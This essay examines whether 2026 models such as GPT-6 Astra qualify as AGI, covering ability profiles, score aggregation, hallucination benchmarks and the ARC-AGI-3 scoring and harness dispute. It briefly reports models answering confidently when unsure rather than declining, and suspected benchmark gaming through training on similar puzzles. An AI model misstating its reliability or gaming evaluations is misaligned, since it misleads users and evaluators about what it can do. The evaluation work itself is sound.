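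Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) notes that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. These business ties are a good reason to want evidence, though they don't make him wrong.

Huang had also said in March that "we've achieved AGI", well before Astra. He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked when AI would be able to start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion, and he pointed out that the company didn't have to keep that value forever. Few researchers accept this definition, according to Fortune (2026). A company needs only some human abilities to succeed, and a fashionable one might briefly reach $1 billion without much ability. Huang did not mention this benchmark in September.

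Marcus replied that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, and that Astra fell short of conventional definitions despite real progress in areas such as programming (Expansión, *La AGI ha llegado*, 2026). On release day, he had called the model impressive but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks (Marcus, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). By September 6, he thought Astra might manage one or two.

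The AGI Society published its comparison on September 10. The society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold for AGI, and that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for it. It therefore compared Astra's results with many proposed tests, including the imitation game, the employment test and the ten tasks. For the imitation game, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some proposed dimensions of intelligence.

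The AGI Society also cautioned against giving Astra credit for other systems' work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what OpenAI can build than of whether Astra is AGI.

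### Which definitions Astra met

Astra met the weaker definitions. If mastering language is enough, its predecessors already qualified. The consultancy Forrester had forecast a first stage, "competent AGI", which acts effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over days. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that this stage is now arriving. But such a system is neither very general nor "highly autonomous", so it could fail OpenAI's own definition.

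Astra made a strong start towards meeting Chollet's definition. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. However, it scored only 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, compared with 99.9 per cent in one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, declined to call Astra AGI. Huxiu adds that Astra invented useful notation during these games but discarded it instead of building on it in later tasks. This suggests that Astra learns efficiently within a task but much less well across tasks.

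Marcus estimates that Astra fell well short of eight of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet and no panel has judged the result, but the gap is too large for a small bias to explain.

The evidence also suggests that Astra doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete multistep business workflows. It also ranked lower than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. These results don't compare Astra with workers across the whole economy, so they can't settle the question, but a system that outperformed people at most paid work would probably do better on business workflows.

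Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build the billion-dollar company Huang describes, but that nobody had yet seen an agent do it. The nearest example in Huxiu is a small AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

Nobody has tested Astra against Legg's minimal AGI. Doing so would take months of searching for failures with full access to the system. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but his prediction hasn't been tested. Full AGI is an even harder standard to meet. Astra hasn't been tested for universal intelligence either, and the exact form of that measure can't be used because nobody can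 compute it. The psychometric definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses a well-educated adult as the standard and requires a separate score for each ability.

Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree about what AGI is, and a more capable model would not resolve that. Their dispute could therefore continue after AGI arrived, so Huxiu is wrong to treat it as evidence that AGI has not arrived.

### What later models changed

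Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Models since September have gone further than Astra, most clearly in mathematics. Their progress matters little for Legg's minimal AGI until outside teams get the access they need. It matters more for the ten tasks, because the bet covers AI systems in general, not only Astra.

Converting proofs now looks much more achievable, because Astra has already formalized the Navier–Stokes solution. A system that did that and all six tasks in the lower two groups would have completed seven. The eighth would have to be a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. In 2024 the discovery might have seemed the least likely of these. The judges may now have to decide whether solving a famous mathematical problem counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery, which the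 wording of the bet doesn't settle.

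## Scoring a system's abilities one by one

An ability profile shows which abilities an AI system lacks, and without that information, knowing that the system failed a test for AGI is not much use. To build a profile, evaluators divide intelligence into separate abilities, test the system on each one, and report the scores side by side. Current AI systems have jagged profiles, meaning they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, which a single total score can hide.

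### Ten domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed profile. It defines AGI as a system that thinks at least as well as a well-educated adult, across as wide a range of tasks. Marcus, the sceptic behind the ten-task bet, is one of the 33 authors, so the definition has support beyond enthusiasts.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built it from over a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on others, the tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

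Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains for AI, each worth 10 points. They weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. The table shows a simplified sample item for each domain and the points they awarded to two OpenAI models.

| Domain | Sample item | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
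| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in her can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
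| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned a combined 29 out of 30 points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which is just over half of its total score. Large amounts of training text help most in these domains.

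A low domain score can have a fairly narrow cause. In working memory, GPT-5 earned full marks for text, nothing for sound, and one point out of four for images and video, so its score of 4 out of 10 mostly reflects a weakness with sound, images and video. In long-term memory retrieval, it earned four of the six points for producing ideas fluently but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One item in the hallucination test is a question about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

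Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks behind these scores and give examples, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. They invite people to grade systems themselves with the best tests available at the time. This means developers can't simply train a model on the answers, but two careful graders could reach different totals, so a gap of a few points means little. A score of 100 is also a higher bar than the definition suggests, because it represents someone who has mastered every domain. Many university graduates would presumably fall short.

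### What has changed since 2025

The scores are more than a year old, and Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the project still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Later results give some idea of how a newer model would score in at least a few domains.

AI systems have become far better at mathematics, but GPT-5 already had full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. That result would add nothing to the total, because the scale stops at the level of a proficient adult and can't register superhuman ability.

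GPT-5 lost three points on reasoning, two for induction (working out a rule from examples) and one for adapting when an unstated rule changes. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would earn at least some of these points, though its score there depended heavily on the harness. Adding all three would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60.

Most of the 43 missing points are in memory, perception and speed. The largest single gap is long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero out of ten. Vision is also still a weakness. It accounted for most of the models' wrong answers on a test of questions that people find easy, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026).

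### Comparing a system with a spread of people

Google DeepMind proposed a different kind of profile in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others. Knowledge counts as part of memory, and mathematics is not a separate faculty. A system whose score depends heavily on academic knowledge would probably look less advanced on this profile than on the 2025 one.

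To build the profile, evaluators would first give the system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty that it can't have seen in training. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large representative sample of adults. Finally, they would calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

This comparison is the main advantage over the 2025 profile, which Burnell and colleagues criticise for lacking a robust human baseline. The result is a percentile, as in the Morris grid.

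A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would be more impressive than it sounds. If scores on the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would do so. The scores are related, but even if they were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about 9 per cent of people would do so. A system could therefore miss this target and still have a more even profile than most people.

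Burnell and colleagues haven't published a profile of any real system, and the three profiles in their paper are hypothetical. To fill the gaps in the available tests, they launched a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. It covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes simple games that zxsimon, one of the winners, built with a partner to test executive functions. In one set, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. A Claude Haiku model recognised that its farm could no longer be ready in time and called the decision a critical mistake, but kept building anyway. Another set is a simplified monster battle with hidden strengths and weaknesses.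 Some models struggled with it, while all five human testers found it trivial.

The games isolate a recognisable weakness, but five testers are far from a representative sample. The failures zxsimon describes in detail also involve smaller models, so they are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

DeepMind announced the contest's winners in June. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, a polemic from nocode.tech, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that critics complained AI had written a different winning entry. The article offers little evidence about the quality of either benchmark. The contest produced new tests but did not complete a profile.

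### Turning ten scores into one

People will want a single number, and the way they calculate it can matter more than the test results. As percentages, GPT-5's ten domain scores have this arithmetic mean:

$$\frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10}=57$$

An arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness. A system with full marks in mathematics and zero in memory gets the same average as one with half marks in both.

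The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 scores 0 on long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean is 0. The geometric mean of its other nine scores is 58.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise between the two. His formula covers a whole family of means:

$$\text{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

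Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati averages the result over all $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24 per cent by this method and GPT-4 gets 7. He starts from an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57, which makes little difference.

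The zero causes a problem here too, because the formula is undefined at zero when $p$ is negative. Fourati replaces zero with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent, which depends partly on the replacement value. If he had used 1 per cent, the geometric mean would be about 39 and the overall score about 36. No test of GPT-5's memory was precise enough to justify one value over the other.

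Small improvements can also have huge effects. Fourati considers what would happen if long-term memory storage rose from 0 to 30 per cent and everything else stayed the same:

| Method | GPT-5 as published | With 30 per cent for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 |
| Fourati's average | 24 | About 54 |

This is a minor improvement by the arithmetic mean, but the system's score more than doubles under Fourati's method, which makes the system seem to have covered a large part of the distance to AGI. Neither result is obviously wrong, but someone who saw only one could badly misjudge the rate of progress.

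Fourati argues that his figure is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities and can be similar by chance.

### When a zero should sink the total

Whether a zero in one domain should sharply lower the total depends on what the total is for. If AGI means matching an educated adult in every domain, a system with a zero is not AGI, whatever its average. The lowest score is enough to show this, so no special mean is needed. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about their own total, and recommend reporting the whole profile because a system with 90 per cent overall and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

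When we predict what a system can do, we should weigh a zero heavily only if the work needs that ability and nothing else can replace it. A deaf mathematician might score close to zero in auditory processing, but that would not mean she lacked general intelligence. Hearing is also almost irrelevant to designing a better AI model. Memory is much harder to do without, because a research project can last for months and depends on remembering what has already failed.

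Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" separately from AGI, as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They say it could arrive before or after AGI. Such a system could have a low total AGI score, which fits Chalmers's point that the self-improvement loop doesn't strictly need human-level general intelligence.

### Remembering after the session ends

A new employee who learns the office filing system on Monday will usually remember it on Tuesday. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on tests of this kind of memory, and the problem is not fully solved.

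A system can carry information forward in three ways. It can keep everything in the context window, which is the text a model can take in at one time. It can save notes, which the harness puts back into the context window later. Or developers can let the network's weights keep changing after release, so that the model itself learns from experience. The third way is closest to how a person learns a skill by practising.

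Hendrycks and colleagues call the reliance on long context windows a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to cover for a weakness. This reliance takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

Burnell and colleagues take a more permissive view. They want to test what a system can do, not how it does it, and they stay neutral about how it stores memories. If saved notes let it remember last week's work, that should count. But they also say robust AI systems should be able to learn and retain new knowledge and skills over time.

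The permissive view seems right for judging whether AI could take over AI research, because the results matter more than the mechanism, but the test has to last long enough to expose a bad workaround. Notes can hold twenty of a user's preferences, but they may not be enough for six months of failed experiments, where the important detail is often one that nobody thought worth writing down.

Two examples from 2026 suggest that AI systems have trouble retaining what they learn. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to an agent called The Duck, which drops its oldest messages so that it can keep playing. This works in a game, but the agent loses whatever those messages contained. Astra, a far more capable system, also failed to carry its notation over from one game to the next. These examples aren't measurements, and without good tests for learning, it is hard to know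 how much systems have improved.

### Knowing what it doesn't know

The evidence on guessing is much better. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* to measure both how much models know and whether they decline to answer when they don't know. The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions in six domains, which an AI agent generated from academic and industry sources.

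The benchmark has three main figures. Accuracy is the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. For the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, with no penalty for declining, so scores run from −100 to 100. To maximise its index, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent confident.

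Hallucination rates vary widely among leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it measured 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

Carbon has an index of 54 and Opus 48, according to Artificial Analysis. Together with the hallucination rates, these figures imply roughly the following for every 100 questions:

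| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

(The rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.) Opus answers more questions correctly, but Carbon ranks higher because it gives far fewer wrong answers. Opus might be the better choice for a quiz. In a long research task, later steps depend on earlier facts, so Carbon's fewer wrong answers could matter more than Opus's additional correct ones.

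Progress has been fast since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, when the best models scored only slightly above zero on the index. In spring 2026, the lowest hallucination rate was still 17 per cent. The results for the Gemini models show that language models can avoid frequent guessing. A low hallucination rate has to be read alongside accuracy, though, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless.

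Developers sometimes calculate "hallucination rate" very differently. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2 to 2 per cent within hours. These low figures don't necessarily conflict with the high rate for Astra's successor. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, gets three wrong and declines two, its hallucination rate is 3 per cent of all questions but 60 per cent by Artificial Analysis's definition (three of the five it didn't get right).

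A model with a high rate may still have some internal sign that it is guessing, and answer anyway because its training rewarded answering. zxsimon suggests using bets to find out. If a model wins $1 for a correct answer, loses $3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining, it should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. Testers could vary the stakes and see whether its choices change as they should.

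### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

A test built for people may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of digits backwards is hard for people because they have to hold the digits in mind. A language model has the list in its context window, so the task is much easier for it. A model may also miscount the letters in a word because it receives text in chunks instead of single letters, so this failure doesn't show that it can't count.

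Human test scores also predict things that machine scores may not. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have decades of evidence linking test results to success at work. zxsimon points out that there is little comparable evidence for language models. A model's high score on a planning test may be no evidence that it can plan a real project.

One reply is that machine abilities are also correlated with one another to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which the abilities of many AI systems were closely correlated with the computing power used in pretraining. But this could just mean that larger models have learned more of everything. It doesn't show that their abilities are structured like human ones.

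Burnell and colleagues have a better reply. They claim only that a machine can or can't do tasks that people do by reasoning or remembering, not that it reasons or remembers the way people do. They would test each faculty with several tasks in different formats, so that a quirk of one test is less likely to decide the result. They concede that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

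This reply works better for low scores than for high ones. If a system can't recall yesterday's conversation, it will struggle with any job that requires remembering earlier conversations, whatever the reason for the failure. If it passes a test of memory or planning, evaluators still have to check whether it can remember or plan on the job.

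## Testing whether a system can learn something new

A model trained on enough planning problems can do well on a planning test and still fail on a problem unlike any it has seen. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to expose this weakness. They come from Chollet and ARC Prize, the nonprofit he co-founded, and follow his view of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Every task is meant to be new to the test-taker and to require only "core knowledge", the basic understanding of objects, number and space that people have from early childhood.

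### How the three versions differ

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

AI systems did poorly on this version for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores of 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. The breakthrough came at the end of 2024 with OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering.

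ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but used rules with several steps. The winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by then reached 37.6 per cent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 per cent. ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, partly because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt did not include it.

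ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on March 25, replaces the puzzles with short video games that have no instructions. In the earlier versions, the solver had all the relevant information from the start. In the games, an agent has to find information by trying things, and it has to work out the goal.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
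| Task | Infer a rule from examples | Infer a rule with several steps | Learn and win an unfamiliar game |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| An early AI score | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 3% (o3, 2025) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

### Playing one game

ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which are only "semi-private" because they have to pass through the AI companies' servers during testing. It keeps the remaining 55 for its competition.

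Each game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent can use at most five keys, undo a move and click on a cell, and the game doesn't advance until it acts. At launch, ARC Prize's prompt began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go".

In a game called cd82, a good player would do roughly this:

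1. Look at the screen, which shows a container and, at the top left, a small coloured pattern. Nothing explains what either is for.
2. Try the available keys. One of them rotates the container.
3. Try another key, which applies paint. The side that changes colour depends on which way the container is facing.
4. Guess that the pattern at the top left is a target to copy.
5. Turn the container to the right side, apply the paint, and repeat until the two patterns match.
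6. Go on to the next level, which builds on the same rules. The game has six levels.

Eight of the eleven people who tried the game cd82 completed it. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from spring 2026, scored zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.7 had seen both the rotation and the paint by its sixth action but never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for games from its training, including the puzzle Flood-It.

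An agent can win a level without understanding it. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the opening level in 37 actions, though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered from the mistake.

### Counting actions instead of answers

ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco to see how well people could play 414 candidate games. About ten people usually tried each game, and each person had only one attempt at it. Participants earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people completed all its levels.

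The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with these people. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median as the human baseline. If there are two middle players, it uses the slower one. The score for a level is:

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the number of actions the agent took. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

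Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. An agent that takes 20 gets $(10/20)^2$, or 25 per cent. One that takes 9 would get 123 per cent, but the cap reduces this to 115. ARC Prize stops an agent after five times the baseline, here 50 actions, so the lowest possible score for completing a level is 4 per cent.

The score for a whole game is a weighted average of its levels:

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

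In this formula, $n$ is the number of levels and $k$ is the number the agent completed. Level 6 counts six times as much as level 1, a tutorial that an agent may complete by luck. The left-hand term prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very fast. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. An agent that matched the baseline on the first five levels and took 20 actions instead of 10 on the last would score $(15 + 6 \times 0.25)/21$, or 79 per cent. If it failed the last level, it would score 71 per cent. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

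(The equation in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent for a level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives 115 as the maximum, and so does the text of the paper.)

The score counts only actions that affect the game. An agent loses no points for reasoning at length between moves, so the score reflects how much experience it needs but not how much computing it uses. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt.

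### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months

The table shows how quickly scores rose in 2026. ARC Prize initially said it used no harness for its official scores, but some software still had to pass frames and actions back and forth. "Minimal" in the table refers to that software. All scores except the one from July 29 are for the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
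|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Minimal |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Minimal |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Minimal |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% (public games) | OpenAI's own |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
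| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. For Astra it lists the Provider Adapter score, so the November scores probably came from that harness too.

Opus 5 might have scored higher with more testing time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testing window was short, so the model played only at its "high" reasoning setting, not at the maximum.

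Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do well on the puzzles but very badly on the games. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. That last score was still slightly below the best commercial model's in early July. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

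Closed models can show this gap too. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model, scored 89 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Smaller or cheaper models may have more trouble with long games. The harness could also explain part of the gap, since these models may not have had the memory features that helped Astra so much.

### The harness dispute

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the low score to how the official harness handled the model's memory.

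At each move, the harness sent Sol the history of the game. Sol reasoned about its next move, then replied with an action and perhaps a brief note. The harness kept the reply and discarded the reasoning. On the next move, the history included Sol's past actions but not the plan behind them, so Sol had to work out much of the game again. This slowed Sol down and made it hard to stick to a strategy.

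The harness also dropped the oldest messages to keep the history within 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 frames. Games can last for hundreds of actions, so an agent could lose its record of the early levels, where the designers introduce the rules.

OpenAI changed two settings. "Retained reasoning" kept Sol's private reasoning available on later moves, and "compaction" summarised the history when it grew too long instead of cutting off the start. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced about one-sixth as much text.

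ARC Prize had a good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but zero on another. Much of the intelligence in a harness like this comes from the people who wrote it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got further by making models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They also reran weak games with a stronger model and kept the better score. That is reasonable if the aim is to build a good player, but it makes the results a poor basis for comparing models.

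Chollet responded to OpenAI by distinguishing harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark from general settings that every customer can use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts the general settings as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction seems right, because retained reasoning contains no hints about the games, and the human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next.

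ARC Prize now has two official harnesses and reports their results separately. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each developer built for its own model, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

Astra's scores depended heavily on whether the harness kept its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, they range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. With the Provider Adapter, which keeps the earlier reasoning, they range from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, so extra effort made almost no difference. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning turned off (35.2 per cent) than at low effort (17.5 per cent), perhaps because it put more of its working into the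 visible notes, which that harness kept.

Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is stronger than these results support. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in July and scored 38.3 per cent. It played the public games rather than the semi-private ones, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points. The harness let Astra use its ability, but most of the improvement over Sol must have come from the model.

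The Provider Adapter score is the better guide to whether an AI system can learn a new game, because it reflects how people would use the model. The Standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra's 62.7 per cent falls well short of that.

### Why "humans score 100 per cent" and "the average tester scores 48 per cent" can both be true

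ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. They could be different people for each game, so the figure doesn't mean that any one person could complete them all. OpenAI used the logs of human play to estimate that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the public games. People completed the whole game in 145 of the 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, but only two of the fourteen who tried one of the hardest games did.

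The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed. If ten people try a one-level game and five complete it, in 8, 9, 10, 12 and 20 actions, the median is 10, so an AI agent that takes 10 actions scores 100 per cent. The three fastest people also score 100 per cent, because the cap for a whole game is 100. The other two who finish score 69 and 25 per cent, and the five who fail score zero, so the average for all ten is 39 per cent.

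ARC-AGI-2 had a similar gap. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, at least two people had solved each puzzle, but the average person scored 60 per cent.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get a striking result. The criticism is partly right. The human score is 100 per cent by definition, squaring punishes slow play heavily, and ARC Prize kept only games that people had managed to complete. But a fairer human figure of about 48 per cent would still have been far above every model's score in March. momom2 also predicted that the measure would be close to all-or-nothing, and the scores of 7.8, 30.2 and 62.7 per cent since then suggest otherwise.

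The choice of human figure affects when AI caught up. Astra passed the average tester in September with either harness. If the standard is the baseline on every level, Astra almost reached it with the Provider Adapter, and GPT-6.2 reached it in November. But the 48 per cent estimate is only a rough guide to the semi-private games. ARC Prize's technical paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

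### What a perfect score shows

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but not proof of AGI, mainly because the games are much simpler than the real world. They have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal that an agent can definitely reach. A research project may have none of these features. A repeated experiment can give a different result, and nobody may know whether the question has an answer.

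ARC Prize also designed the games to be short enough for people to finish within about 20 minutes, so a perfect score is weak evidence of whether a system can build on what it learned last month. Mistakes also do little harm, since an agent can often undo a move, whereas a failed training run can use up a lot of scarce computing power.

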